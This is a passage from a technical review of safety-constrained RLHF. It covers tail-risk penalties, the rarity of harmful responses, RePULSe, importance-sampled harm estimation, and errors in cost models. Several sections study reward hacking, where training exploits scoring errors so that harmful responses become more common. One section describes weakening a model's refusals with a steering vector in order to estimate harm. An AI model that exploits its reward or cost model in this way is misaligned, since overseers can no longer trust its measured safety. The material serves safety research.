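| Wang | 96% (0) | 5.7 (5.0) | 27.9 (15.0) |
| Power | 96% (1) | −3.5 (6.3) | 9.5 (8.7) |
| Exponential | 96% (1) | 8.2 (11.0) | 22.2 (10.0) |

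The cost model rated 93% of Safe RLHF's responses safe, compared with 55% of the reference model's. The paper states that RAD models produced a higher share of safe responses than both baselines, but on average the uniform and VaR versions had a lower share than Safe RLHF.

The CVaR result is the clearest sign that the weighting matters. That policy had a higher mean cost than Safe RLHF but a much lower cost in the worst tenth, and more of its responses were safe. However, the CVaR, VaR and linear versions were less helpful, winning less often against Safe RLHF in comparisons scored by the reward model. The other four were about as helpful as Safe RLHF. The Wang, power and exponential versions therefore offered the best combination, with 96% of responses rated safe and no clear loss of helpfulness.

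Three seeds are too few to rank the weightings with confidence. The CVaR average of 97% is only one standard deviation above the uniform average, and less than one above the VaR average, because the uniform and VaR results varied so much between runs. The CVaR runs were notable for their consistency as well as their average.

The comparison with Safe RLHF also changes both the training algorithm and the constraint. Safe RLHF used PPO with critic networks, while RAD used REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method, with two responses per prompt, each serving as the baseline for the other. This reduced the number of GPUs from four to two. The uniform version provides a partial check, since it uses RAD's algorithm without emphasizing the tail, and its safe share was close to Safe RLHF's. The threshold $\kappa=10$ is also not equally strict for every weighting. A policy can meet the uniform constraint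 by making harmless responses safer, but to meet the CVaR constraint it has to improve the worst tenth.

The safe shares also depend on the cost model's zero point. The paper says the cost model was trained with the standard ranking loss, which does not fix that point, but also says the training followed the Safe RLHF procedure, which does. If the model was trained on rankings alone, the line between safe and harmful is arbitrary.

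### A second test with a different judge

The researchers also tested the models on HarmBench, a collection of adversarial prompts that request harmful content, and had GPT-4o-mini choose the less harmful of two responses. Every RAD version won between 67% and 77% of comparisons against the reference, and Safe RLHF won 68%. The table shows the results of RAD against Safe RLHF. The remaining comparisons were ties.

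| Weighting | RAD less harmful | Safe RLHF less harmful |
|---|---:|---:|
| Uniform | 38.0% (6.9) | 39.8% (8.4) |
| VaR | 39.6% (10.6) | 31.8% (9.7) |
| CVaR | 28.6% (7.8) | 24.9% (6.6) |
| Linear | 34.2% (2.8) | 28.9% (13.4) |
| Wang | 24.7% (1.7) | 25.5% (8.1) |
| Power | 30.4% (2.0) | 20.7% (2.7) |
| Exponential | 28.0% (6.1) | 19.9% (2.2) |

Only the power weighting's lead is clearly larger than the variation between seeds, though the exponential weighting's comes close. CVaR's advantage on the BeaverTails prompts mostly disappears on HarmBench, where VaR did better than CVaR despite having the lowest safe share on BeaverTails. VaR also had the highest win rate against the reference, at 76.6%.

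### How much the VaR result shows

On the BeaverTails prompts, VaR weighting gave the lowest safe share and the widest variation between seeds. It also did not beat Safe RLHF on VaR itself, although a caption in the paper suggests it did. These results fit Basak and Shapiro's result for managers with a VaR limit, and the warning in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* that optimizing a single VaR may not penalize catastrophes enough.

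The experiment is still weak evidence against penalties based on one quantile, because the smoothed version covered a broad band of quantiles and the HarmBench results suggest the opposite. In other work, Li and colleagues report that their method met its quantile limits in simulated robot tasks and earned higher returns than competing methods. Wang and colleagues also improved the quantiles they targeted in language models.

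Li and colleagues also changed the updates to the multiplier $\lambda$, slowing its increases and speeding up its decreases. Early in training, the quantile can be several times the limit, so with ordinary updates $\lambda$ rises sharply and takes a long time to come down, which makes the policy too cautious. RAD adopted their gradient but kept the ordinary updates, which may have contributed to the differences between seeds.

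None of the seven versions used a partial moment with a fixed target, so all of them could reward further improvement in responses that were already harmless. To test whether a fixed target does better than a tail that moves with the policy, the researchers could have trained one more policy on $\max(C,0)$, using the same algorithm and a cost model whose zero point they had checked.

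## Harmful responses too rare to appear in training batches

A penalty on the rectified cost is zero for every response whose cost is below the target, so it can change a policy only through the harmful responses in each batch. As training succeeds, those responses become so rare that most batches contain none.

Suppose one response in 10,000 is harmful and each batch has 512 responses. The chance that a batch contains at least one harmful response is $1-0.9999^{512}$, or about 5%. In the other 95% of batches, a one-sided penalty of any order is zero, and so is its gradient. If every harmful response has a harm score of 8, a batch with one harmful response has an average score of 0.0156, about 20 times the true average of 0.0008. The estimate is right on average, but it produces rare, large updates. Harm this rare can still matter, because a service that answers a million queries a day would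 give about 100 harmful responses daily.

Harmful responses can also be too rare to appear in tests. If none of $n$ responses is harmful, the 95% upper confidence bound $p$ on the rate of harmful responses solves $(1-p)^n=0.05$, which gives about $3/n$. A batch of 512 with no harmful responses therefore rules out only rates above about 0.6%. A perfect score on the 518 prompts that Peng and colleagues used to test RePO would have given almost the same bound.

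| True rate of harmful responses | Chance that a batch of 512 contains one | Clean responses needed to show the rate is no higher |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 99.4% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 40% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 3,000,000 |

When a model is mostly safe, the weights given by the plain cost and the CVaR of the worst 10% mainly separate harmless responses from one another, even though they still look useful in every batch.

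### Why the gradient also weakens

Larger batches would contain more harmful responses, but the exact gradient also shrinks as harmful responses become rarer. For example, if a policy has one parameter $z$ and answers a prompt harmfully with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$, the shortfall probability is $p$ and its derivative with respect to $z$ is $p(1-p)$. This derivative is 0.25 when half the responses are harmful and about 0.0001 when one in 10,000 is, which is about 2,500 times smaller.

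Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* that, for any prompt, the size of the gradient is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's own responses, raised to the power 2/3. A penalty of 1 with probability $p$ has a standard deviation of 0.5 when $p$ is one half and 0.01 when $p$ is one in 10,000, so the bound is about 14 times lower in the second case. Adam, the usual optimizer, does not solve the problem because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, and prompts whose rewards vary little still contribute little compared with the others.

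The variation also disappears when a policy answers a prompt harmfully almost every time. The shortfall penalty is then 1 for nearly every response, so its gradient is weak even though the penalty is at its highest. The rectified cost does better here if the harmful responses differ in severity. In the 2023 experiments, a short round of supervised fine-tuning was the most promising remedy, because its gradient does not depend on the model already producing good responses.

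In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the bound to show that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average reward variance at the start of training. They then fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model with several reward models, all adjusted to the same scale, and used a strong public reward model as the true reward. One reward model ranked every pair of responses correctly but gave them similar scores. Training with it raised the true reward more slowly than training with less accurate models that separated the responses more. Across the reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses.

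Neither paper studied a penalty for harm, and the results carry over only in part. The reward for helpfulness still varies between responses, so training keeps improving helpfulness rather than stalling, while the penalty contributes almost nothing. A weak gradient is also expected near the minimum of a penalty, and it is a problem only for a developer who needs a rate of harmful responses well below one in 10,000. Raising the multiplier $\lambda$ strengthens the expected gradient by making the rare updates larger, but it does not put more harmful responses in the batch.

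### RePULSe: a second model that samples bad responses

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, address the shortage by training a second language model to produce low-reward responses. Their method, RePULSe, then makes those responses less likely under the main policy. For each prompt it aims at the distribution

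$$\pi_{\mathrm{low}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,e^{-c\,r(x,y)},$$

which favours responses that have a low reward $r$ but are still fairly likely under the current policy. A larger $c$ concentrates it on the worst ones. Nobody can sample from $\pi_{\mathrm{low}}$ directly, so the second model, $q$, learns to approximate it while the policy trains. The loss for $q$ penalizes it heavily for missing any kind of low-reward response, and the algorithm corrects the remaining mismatch by weighting each sample by $\pi_{\mathrm{low}}/q$.

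The policy then steps against the direction

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big]\;+\;\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{low}}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big].$$

The first term is ordinary reinforcement learning with a baseline $b$. The second term, weighted by $\eta$, lowers the probability of the sampled bad responses, which is the reverse of supervised fine-tuning.

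The second term is the gradient of a risk measure, although Zhao and colleagues do not describe it that way. By the policy-gradient identity, it equals the gradient of $\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[e^{-cr}]$, which is entropic risk multiplied by $c$. They also tried a version of $\pi_{\mathrm{low}}$ that keeps only responses with a reward below a threshold, which makes the term the gradient of the logarithm of the shortfall probability. In the one-parameter example, taking the logarithm changes the derivative from $p(1-p)$ to $1-p$, so the push stays near full strength as $p$ approaches zero.

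Because the logarithm is averaged over prompts, a tenfold reduction in the probability of a harmful response counts the same on a prompt that produces one half the time as on a prompt that produces one in a billion responses. In the exponential version, adding a constant to every reward also leaves $\pi_{\mathrm{low}}$ unchanged, so training keeps pushing down the lowest-scoring responses even when all of them are harmless.

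In an early variant, Zhao and colleagues applied ordinary reinforcement learning to the low-reward samples, comparing each reward with the samples' average reward. This raised the probability of responses that were bad but not the worst, and the policy soon learned to produce low-reward text. RA-RLHF has a milder form of this flaw because its tail is far less extreme.

### What RePULSe achieved

The first experiment used DistilGPT2, a very small model, with one prompt and responses of at most two tokens. With responses this short, the researchers could calculate the exact probability of a response containing a word from a list of mostly swear words. Standard methods reduced this probability quickly and then made little further progress. RePULSe continued to reduce it, reaching a much lower level with almost the same average reward.

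The larger experiments had two settings, each with 20,000 training prompts, some of them adversarial.

| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | SmolLM, 135 million parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
| Longest response | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Responses per batch | 250 | 80 |
| Reward that counts as bad | Below −5 | Below −7 |
| Test responses per seed | 50,000 | 10,000 |
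| Seeds | 10 | 5 |

The experiments compared RePULSe with PPO, REINFORCE, REINFORCE with an extra penalty that grows exponentially as the reward falls, and a version of RePULSe that drew its bad responses from the policy instead of a learned sampler. RePULSe needs two sets of samples at each step, so it got half as many policy updates to keep the total number of samples equal across methods. It still reached a better trade-off between average return and the share of bad responses, mainly where that share was low. The version without the learned sampler did worse, which suggests that the sampler itself helped.

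Zhao and colleagues also measured CVaR, choosing tails whose rewards were similar to those of the bad responses. The tails were the worst 0.01% of responses in the first setting and the worst 0.3% in the second, so bad responses were probably about that rare. At those rates, a batch would contain a bad response about 2.5% of the time in the first setting and 21% in the second. In the first setting, testing 50,000 responses from each run would yield only about five bad ones.

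In these settings, "return" means reward minus a KL penalty, and making bad responses rarer eventually lowers it. The policy with the highest return still gives bad responses a small probability because the reference model does, and any policy that gives them less must have a lower return. RePULSe can reduce this drop in return but cannot eliminate it. The main runs of the two-token experiment had no KL penalty, which is why improving safety did not appear to lower the return there. Values of $\eta$ between 0.1 and 0.2 usually worked best, and higher values lowered the return too much.

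In preliminary tests on SmolLM, the researchers tried Roy's penalty directly, subtracting a constant from the reward of every response below a threshold to penalize the shortfall probability. It performed about as well as the exponential penalty. A threshold of −3 reduced the share of responses below −5 more than a threshold of −5 did (the paper prints these numbers without their minus signs). The researchers suspect that learning to avoid the milder failures also helped the model avoid the worse ones. With a higher threshold, more responses in each batch fall below it, so a developer facing rare harm has a practical reason to set the threshold above the level that matters.

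The evidence is limited because both models are small, their responses are short, and strong KL penalties kept training close to convergence. With weaker penalties, RePULSe fell far behind competing methods that had twice as many updates. The researchers expect more computing power to reverse this, but did not test it. They also expect the sampler to have more trouble with a model that is already safe, since it would find few bad responses to learn from. Responses counted as bad if they scored low on the same reward model that guided training. The method also produces a second model trained to produce bad responses, which would be dangerous at scale if someone stole or leaked it.

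RePULSe also seemed to make models harder to attack with automatically optimized text added to the prompt, though the test used only ten prompts.

### Estimating rare harm with a less safe model

A developer who only wants to know how often a model fails can use the same idea without using the result for training. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first showed how much ordinary tests miss. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to bypass safety training, and counted the requests that drew at least one harmful response.

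| Model | One response, most likely token at each step | 10,000 random responses |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

To avoid drawing 10,000 responses to every request, they made a less safe version of each model by adding a refusal-weakening vector to its internal activations. They sampled from this version and weighted each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the less safe version. Suppose harmful responses have a total probability of 0.0001 under the original model and 0.05 under the less safe version, and that this ratio is the same for each harmful response. Of 500 samples from the less safe version, about 25 are harmful and each has a weight of 0.002, so the estimated probability of a harmful response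 from the original model is $25\times0.002/500=0.0001$. Sampling the original model 500 times would produce no harmful responses 95% of the time.

The method works well only if the unsafe model fails in the same ways as the original. If it rarely produces some kind of harmful response that the original does produce, most estimates will be too low. Angell and colleagues therefore blended the two models' predictions or switched back to the original after the first few tokens, and searched for the settings that gave the most reliable estimates. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates near one in 10,000. Some of their estimates are far below that rate, too low to check with 10,000 ordinary samples.

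The estimates also showed that rewording a request can greatly change the chance of a harmful response. Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated 1-in-8-million chance of answering harmfully when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but one of 25 rewordings raised the chance to 28%. A low rate on one prompt is therefore weak evidence about similar prompts. With estimates for many prompts, Angell and colleagues could predict how bad the worst prompt in an unseen set would be. They built on *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), which forecasts how risk grows with the number of queries. Such forecasts assume that future queries resemble those in the evaluation.

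The same samples could estimate a partial moment. With $k$ responses $y_i$ from the unsafe model $q$, the estimate is

$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{q(y_i\mid x)}\,\max(C(x,y_i)-t,0)^n.$$

Multiplying each term by $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ would estimate the penalty's gradient, so most batches would contain useful examples. This would fix the sampling problem, but the exact gradient would still be small. Neither RePULSe nor the work of Angell and colleagues includes such a training run.

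### When the prompts are rare

A harm rate of one in 10,000 can mean that every prompt occasionally produces a harmful response, or that one prompt in 10,000 always does. RePULSe and the reweighting method look for rare responses to given prompts, while *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., September 2026) looks for rare prompts.

RareTrap generates random 40-token prompts by a fixed procedure and scores the response to each. It keeps the 10% of prompts with the most severe responses, makes small random changes to them to get a new set with responses at least as severe, and repeats until enough responses pass the target. Each round multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1. For Qwen3-14B, three rounds, followed by a set in which 41% of responses passed the target, gave an estimate of $0.1^3\times0.41=0.00041$ from 3,700 responses. Ordinary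 sampling with that many responses would have found one or two cases.

The study covered ten open-weight models, along with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It measured wasted computation rather than harmful content, counting responses of at least 20,000 tokens and, for the open models, responses with extreme repetition. With the same distribution of prompts, the chance of an overlong response among the open models ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. It was 1.3% for GPT-5.4 and 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, both at high reasoning settings.

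Changing the small model that shaped the random prompts changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100, so Eshra and colleagues say that their figures are for comparing models and do not estimate how often users would see these failures. The method needs only a measure of severity, so it could use a cost score in place of length, but the developer would still need a realistic distribution of prompts.

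### Confidence about an average

HC-RLHF, the high-confidence version of Safe RLHF from Chittepu and colleagues, returns a model only if an upper bound $U$ on its average cost meets the limit. With responses to $m$ held-out prompts, the bound is

$$U=\bar C+\frac{\hat s}{\sqrt m}\,t_{1-\delta,\,m-1},$$

where $\bar C$ and $\hat s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the costs and $t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$ is a quantile of Student's t-distribution. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the chance of returning a model whose true average exceeds the limit is at most $\delta$. The proof assumes independent samples, a normally distributed sample mean, and the same mix of prompts in testing and in use.

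Their 30 runs without a failure used $\delta=10\%$. By the $3/n$ rule, zero failures in 30 runs is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10%, so the result only just supports the guarantee. Every trained model also passed the held-out test, so the runs give no example of the test rejecting a bad model.

A developer can be nearly certain that a model meets a limit on mean cost even though some of its responses are harmful. Suppose that 40 of 4,000 held-out responses are harmful, with a cost of 8 each, and the rest have a cost of −4. The mean is −3.88 and $U$ is −3.86, so the model meets a limit of −3. More data would make the developer surer of the mean, but the model would still meet the limit.

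Replacing the cost with the rectified cost in the same test would not be enough. If all 4,000 responses were harmless, the mean and standard deviation would both be zero, so $U$ would be too. The test would imply that the model is never harmful, even though harmful response rates of up to 0.075% are consistent with the data. The test assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed, which does not hold when nearly every value is zero.

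A test of the shortfall probability should instead count violations and use the binomial distribution. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one response in 10,000 is harmful, a developer needs about 30,000 responses with no violations, 47,000 with one, or 105,000 with five. Each test needs new prompts, because a developer who retrains after each failure and reuses the same prompts will eventually pass by luck.

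A test of a partial moment also needs a maximum cost, because otherwise a single unseen response could raise the average to any level. Suppose costs cannot exceed 20 and the order-one moment must be at most 0.01. With no violations in $n$ responses, the moment is at most $20\times3/n$, so 6,000 clean responses are enough. At order two, the same limit requires 120,000 because the largest possible value is $20^2$. Chittepu and colleagues mention Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative to the t-test for bounded costs. It is valid for a partial moment, but it ignores how many values are zero, and at order one it would require about six million responses.

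## Errors in the harm score

A test can show that a model rarely gives responses with a cost above zero, but it assumes the cost model's scores are correct. Errors in the scores affect each penalty differently. Suppose a policy gives many different responses, all harmless with a true cost of −1, and the cost model adds a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2.

| Measure | With correct scores | With errors |
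|---|---:|---:|
| Mean cost | −1 | −1 |
| Order 0: shortfall probability | 0% | 31% |
| Order 1: mean rectified cost | 0 | 0.40 |
| Order 2: semivariance about the target | 0 | 0.84 |
| CVaR of the worst 10% | −1 | 2.51 |

Errors in the harm score that cancel in the mean do not cancel in a partial moment. Rectified scores cannot fall below zero, so a score that is too low cannot offset one that is too high. These errors affect the second-order moment most because it squares the largest of them.

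More sampling does not help, because a trained cost model repeats the same error every time it scores the same text. Averaging several cost models can help. With four models whose errors are independent, the standard deviation falls to 1, the flagged share to 16%, and both the order-one and order-two moments to about 0.08. The developer must average the scores before rectifying them, because the average of four rectified scores would still be 0.40. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves that averaging removes independent errors but not shared ones. Shared errors are likely when developers fine-tune all the cost models from the same base model.

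### Harmful responses just below the target

Scoring a harmful response as safe is the more dangerous error. Suppose a response has a true harm of 2 but a score of −0.1. A partial moment with target zero does not penalize it, so training treats it the same as the safest response. It may even become more likely, because it takes up some of the probability that flagged responses lose. With $k/\beta=0.5$ and equal rewards, a penalty proportional to the score would still divide its odds relative to a response scored −5 by about 12.

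The difference can be large. Suppose a reference model produces harmless responses, with a true harm value of −1, and harmful ones, with a true harm value of +1, equally often. All responses have equal rewards, and the scoring error is the same as before. A very strong one-sided penalty of any order eliminates every response scored above zero. This removes 69% of the harmful responses and 31% of the harmless ones, so 31% of the remaining responses are harmful. Raising the penalty's weight further has no effect because the measured penalty is already zero.

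With the plain cost, the harmful share falls to 12% at $k/\beta=1$ and to 1.8% at $k/\beta=2$. The errors have the same distribution in both groups, so they multiply both groups' weights by the same factor and do not change the odds between them. This advantage depends on the errors being independent of harm. The plain cost also still favours the lowest-scoring responses, which may be refusals.

### A stricter target and its price

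A developer can keep the one-sided penalty and move the target below zero, which leaves a safety margin for responses whose harm scores are too low. The table continues the example with a penalty strong enough to eliminate every response that scores above the target.

| Target | Harmless responses lost | Harmful responses missed | Harmful share of what remains |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 31% | 31% | 31% |
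| −1 | 50% | 16% | 24% |
| −2 | 69% | 7% | 18% |
| −3 | 84% | 2% | 13% |

A target of −3 removes nearly all the harmful responses but also five sixths of the harmless ones. With a real policy, refusals or vaguer answers would replace the lost harmless responses, which would mostly be useful answers on sensitive subjects. A weaker penalty would keep more of the harmless answers but also more of the harmful ones, so improving both columns requires a more accurate cost model.

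The margins in other methods protect less against errors in the harm score. A policy can meet the stricter average-cost limit of Dai and colleagues just by making its refusals safer. The margin that Chittepu and colleagues add accounts for sampling error but not for errors in the cost model's scores.

A margin could also vary with the uncertainty of each score. In *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, Dorka (2024) trained a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each response, not a single score, and then trained a policy on the average of $-e^{-\lambda r}$ over that distribution. This average emphasizes low rewards $r$. The policy gave fewer extremely negative responses than one trained on a single score.

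A developer could average $\max(C,0)$ over a predicted distribution of costs in the same way. A response with a mean of −1 would then have a penalty of 0.40 if the standard deviation were 2, and 0.004 if it were 0.5. Here the 0.40 would be deliberate caution, rather than a result of error as in the first example. But Dorka's distribution represents disagreement among raters, not gaps in the training data, so it could be narrow and wrong for a kind of text the raters never saw.

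### Why optimization makes errors worse

The errors on a policy's initial responses understate the problem, because training changes which responses the policy gives. Once a one-sided penalty has eliminated every flagged response, the only harmful responses left are those whose harm the cost model underrates, and the reward can make these more common. If the harmful responses in the example also earn a reward $2\beta$ higher, for instance because they answer a dangerous request in full, their share after training with a target of zero is 77% instead of 31%.

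Monteiro Paes and colleagues give a general formula for how an error in the objective changes the trained policy. Let $N$ be the score used in training minus the true score. Training on the wrong objective multiplies each response's probability under the best policy for the true objective by a factor proportional to $e^{N/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. The effect is therefore exponential in the error and grows as the penalty weakens.

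The size of $N$ depends on the order of the penalty. Suppose a harmful response has a true cost of 4 but a score of −1, and let $k/\beta=1$. Relative to a correctly scored harmless response, the error makes the harmful one 2.7 times too likely under order zero, 55 times under order one and almost nine million times under order two. None of the three orders penalizes the harmful response, so its relative likelihood is the same under all of them. The factors differ because a correct score would have reduced that likelihood more at higher orders, almost to zero under order two. A high order therefore protects against severe harm only when the cost model detects it.

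Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect for reward models in 2022, using a large reward model in place of human judges. As the policy moved away from its reference model, the true reward at first rose with the square root of the KL divergence, then levelled off or fell, while the score used in training kept improving. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, reports the same pattern in methods that train directly on preferences and those that select among finished responses.

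More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward, and $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a KL of roughly $\log(pM)$, further optimization has no information left to use.

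They tested how the peak true reward depends on $M$, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and smaller models trained on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. They used each smaller model to select the best of up to 8,192 responses and recorded the highest true reward reached. A curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted these peaks well, with $R^2$ between 0.947 and 0.992, even when random noise had reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest models, $\log M$ fitted about as well, so the experiment supports slow growth more firmly than the exact formula. If the peak were proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 would raise it by only about 25%.

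These experiments used general reward models and reweighted or selected finished responses instead of training a policy. They did not measure harm.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty limits over-optimization only if extreme errors are rare enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when the reward has a heavy upper tail, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. A heavy upper tail means that the probability of exceeding a level falls more slowly than any exponential as the level rises. Such a policy behaves like the reference model almost all the time but very occasionally gives a response with an enormous reward. If those rewards are errors, the true quality hardly changes.

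When the penalty applies to the plain cost, the dangerous errors are extremely low scores. Suppose a response has a reference probability of one in a million and is mistakenly given a cost of −3,000. Raising its probability to one in a thousand lowers the mean cost by about 3 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.006. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the same reduction would require a KL divergence of at least 1.1. With a heavy tail of low scores, a policy could therefore meet an average-cost limit while barely changing its behaviour.

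A penalty with a floor at zero avoids this failure. The rectified cost turns −3,000 into 0, so an error can at most remove the penalty. Kwa and colleagues make the general point that a bounded reward prevents the failure. They also warn that clipping can hide real extremes, as when a trading system no longer distinguishes large losses from huge ones. The rectified cost clips only the safe side, so severe harm still counts.

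The protection has three limits:

- It does not cover the reward. In $R-k\max(C,0)$, a heavy upper tail in the errors of $R$ is as dangerous as before.
- It requires rectifying each response. A few absurdly low scores could switch off a penalty on the rectified average, unless the scores are bounded like those of Pandit and colleagues.
- It does nothing about ordinary misses. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. A penalty with a floor has no such guarantee. In the earlier example, the errors were normal and independent, and 31% of the remaining responses were still harmful.

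When a harmless response mistakenly gets an extremely high harm score, the main effect is that training eliminates that response. Such errors can also dominate a training batch, especially when the risk measure is of order two.

Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with very high rewards, but using the best sequence 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.03 at a KL divergence of 13.35, which is a very small gain for that much divergence. They did not test a cost model. They note that Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed over-optimization even though reward models appear light-tailed, and they suspect that the errors are not independent of quality.

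### What a unit of cost means

Even a score that predicts preferences perfectly can mislead, because preferences do not measure amounts of harm. In the model of Dai and colleagues, the difference between two responses' scores is the log-odds that annotators would call the first more harmful, and a score of zero marks the boundary between safe and unsafe. A difference of 4 means that about 98% of annotators would agree on which response is more harmful. They might agree that strongly about a rude remark and a slightly ruder one, but split evenly over two recipes for poison.

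Each order requires a different assumption about this scale. Order zero requires only that the boundary is in the right place. Order one requires that equal steps in log-odds are equal amounts of harm. Order two requires that harm grows with the square of the log-odds, an assumption that nothing in the training data supports.

The scale also depends on the annotators. If 90% of them agree that a response is worse than the boundary, its cost is 2.2. If only 75% of a less careful group agree, the same response has a cost of 1.1. The order-one penalty is then half as large and the order-two penalty a quarter as large, though the harm is the same. When annotators always agree, the ranking loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores widens, so the highest costs may depend on how long the cost model trained.

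Comparisons can also leave whole groups of responses with scores that are too high or too low. Monteiro Paes and colleagues consider a dataset in which annotators compare refusals only with refusals and helpful answers only with helpful answers. Adding any constant to every score in one group leaves the ranking loss unchanged. With a fixed target, that constant could determine whether every helpful answer counts as harmful. Safety labels on individual responses, as in Safe RLHF, limit this problem.

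Safe and unsafe labels do not measure how severe a harm is. Pandit and colleagues trained only on these labels and list graded harm as future work. Dorka trained a reward model on numerical ratings of qualities such as harmlessness, which record how much better one response is than another. A cost model trained on severity ratings would give the risk measures of orders one and two a clearer meaning.

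### Tests of cost models

The few direct tests of cost models have given very different results. Dai and colleagues reported that their cost models put between 85% and 96% of test responses on the correct side of zero. Pandit and colleagues tested the Safe RLHF cost model on 1,000 examples from the Safe RLHF test data. It flagged all 534 unsafe responses but also 422 of the 466 safe ones, for an overall accuracy of 58%. Pandit and colleagues' own cost model, trained on the same data with labels alone, flagged 22 of the safe responses and missed 8 of the unsafe ones.

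The gap is just as wide for generated text. On 1,000 of Pandit and colleagues' prompts, the Safe RLHF cost model passed only 94 of the Safe RLHF model's responses, whereas it passed about 91% of that model's responses in the RePO experiments. The prompts differed, and the teams may have used different versions or thresholds. If the scores were too high by a constant, the cost model could rank responses well and still flag nearly all of them. A rectified cost with target zero would then behave much like the plain cost, because few responses would fall below the target.

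Pandit and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the ranking loss. In their example, comparisons outnumber labels two to one, so when a very safe response has a cost of −0.9, the cost of a slightly less safe one rises to 0.1, which marks it as harmful. But in the loss that Dai and colleagues published, every comparison comes with a label for both responses, so each response has one label per comparison. The same calculation then gives −0.45, which is still safe, so the ranking loss does not explain the false alarms.

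Some errors in the harm score may come from sensitivity to alarming words. The Safe RLHF cost model flagged a reply that called social engineering dangerous and unethical and told the user not to attempt it. On XSTest, the cost model classified the Safe RLHF model's responses as correct for 18 of the 250 harmless prompts and 14 of the 200 harmful ones, while human evaluators counted 221 and 179 as correct. A penalty based on such scores would discourage refusals that explain the danger.

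There is less evidence about how accurate the harm score is after training. *BeaverTails* (2023), the paper that introduced the dataset of that name, shows costs falling after Safe RLHF training, but measures this with the same kind of fixed cost model that guided the training. For RePO, the cost model and GPT-4o rated different shares of responses as safe, but largely on different prompts.

Pandit and colleagues provide the most useful check. The new cost model passed 898 responses from the policy trained against it, and humans judged 56 of them (6.2%) unsafe. It also passed 786 responses from the Safe RLHF policy, which had trained against a different cost model, and humans judged 72 of those (9.2%) unsafe. Training against the new cost model therefore did not visibly increase the share of unsafe responses among those it passed. The comparison is incomplete, because the Safe RLHF policy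 may have given harmful responses more often overall, and the results do not show what share of each policy's harmful responses the cost model missed.

No published study appears to measure how true harm changes as a policy trains further against a cost model, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton did for rewards. These papers also don't report what share of responses is harmful at each score near zero, or whether a response scored 8 does more damage than one scored 4. Developers could answer the first two questions by having people label responses from several stages of training, including many that the cost model scored as safe. New labels also help during training. In each round, Dai and colleagues collected them on the latest model's responses and trained a new cost model.
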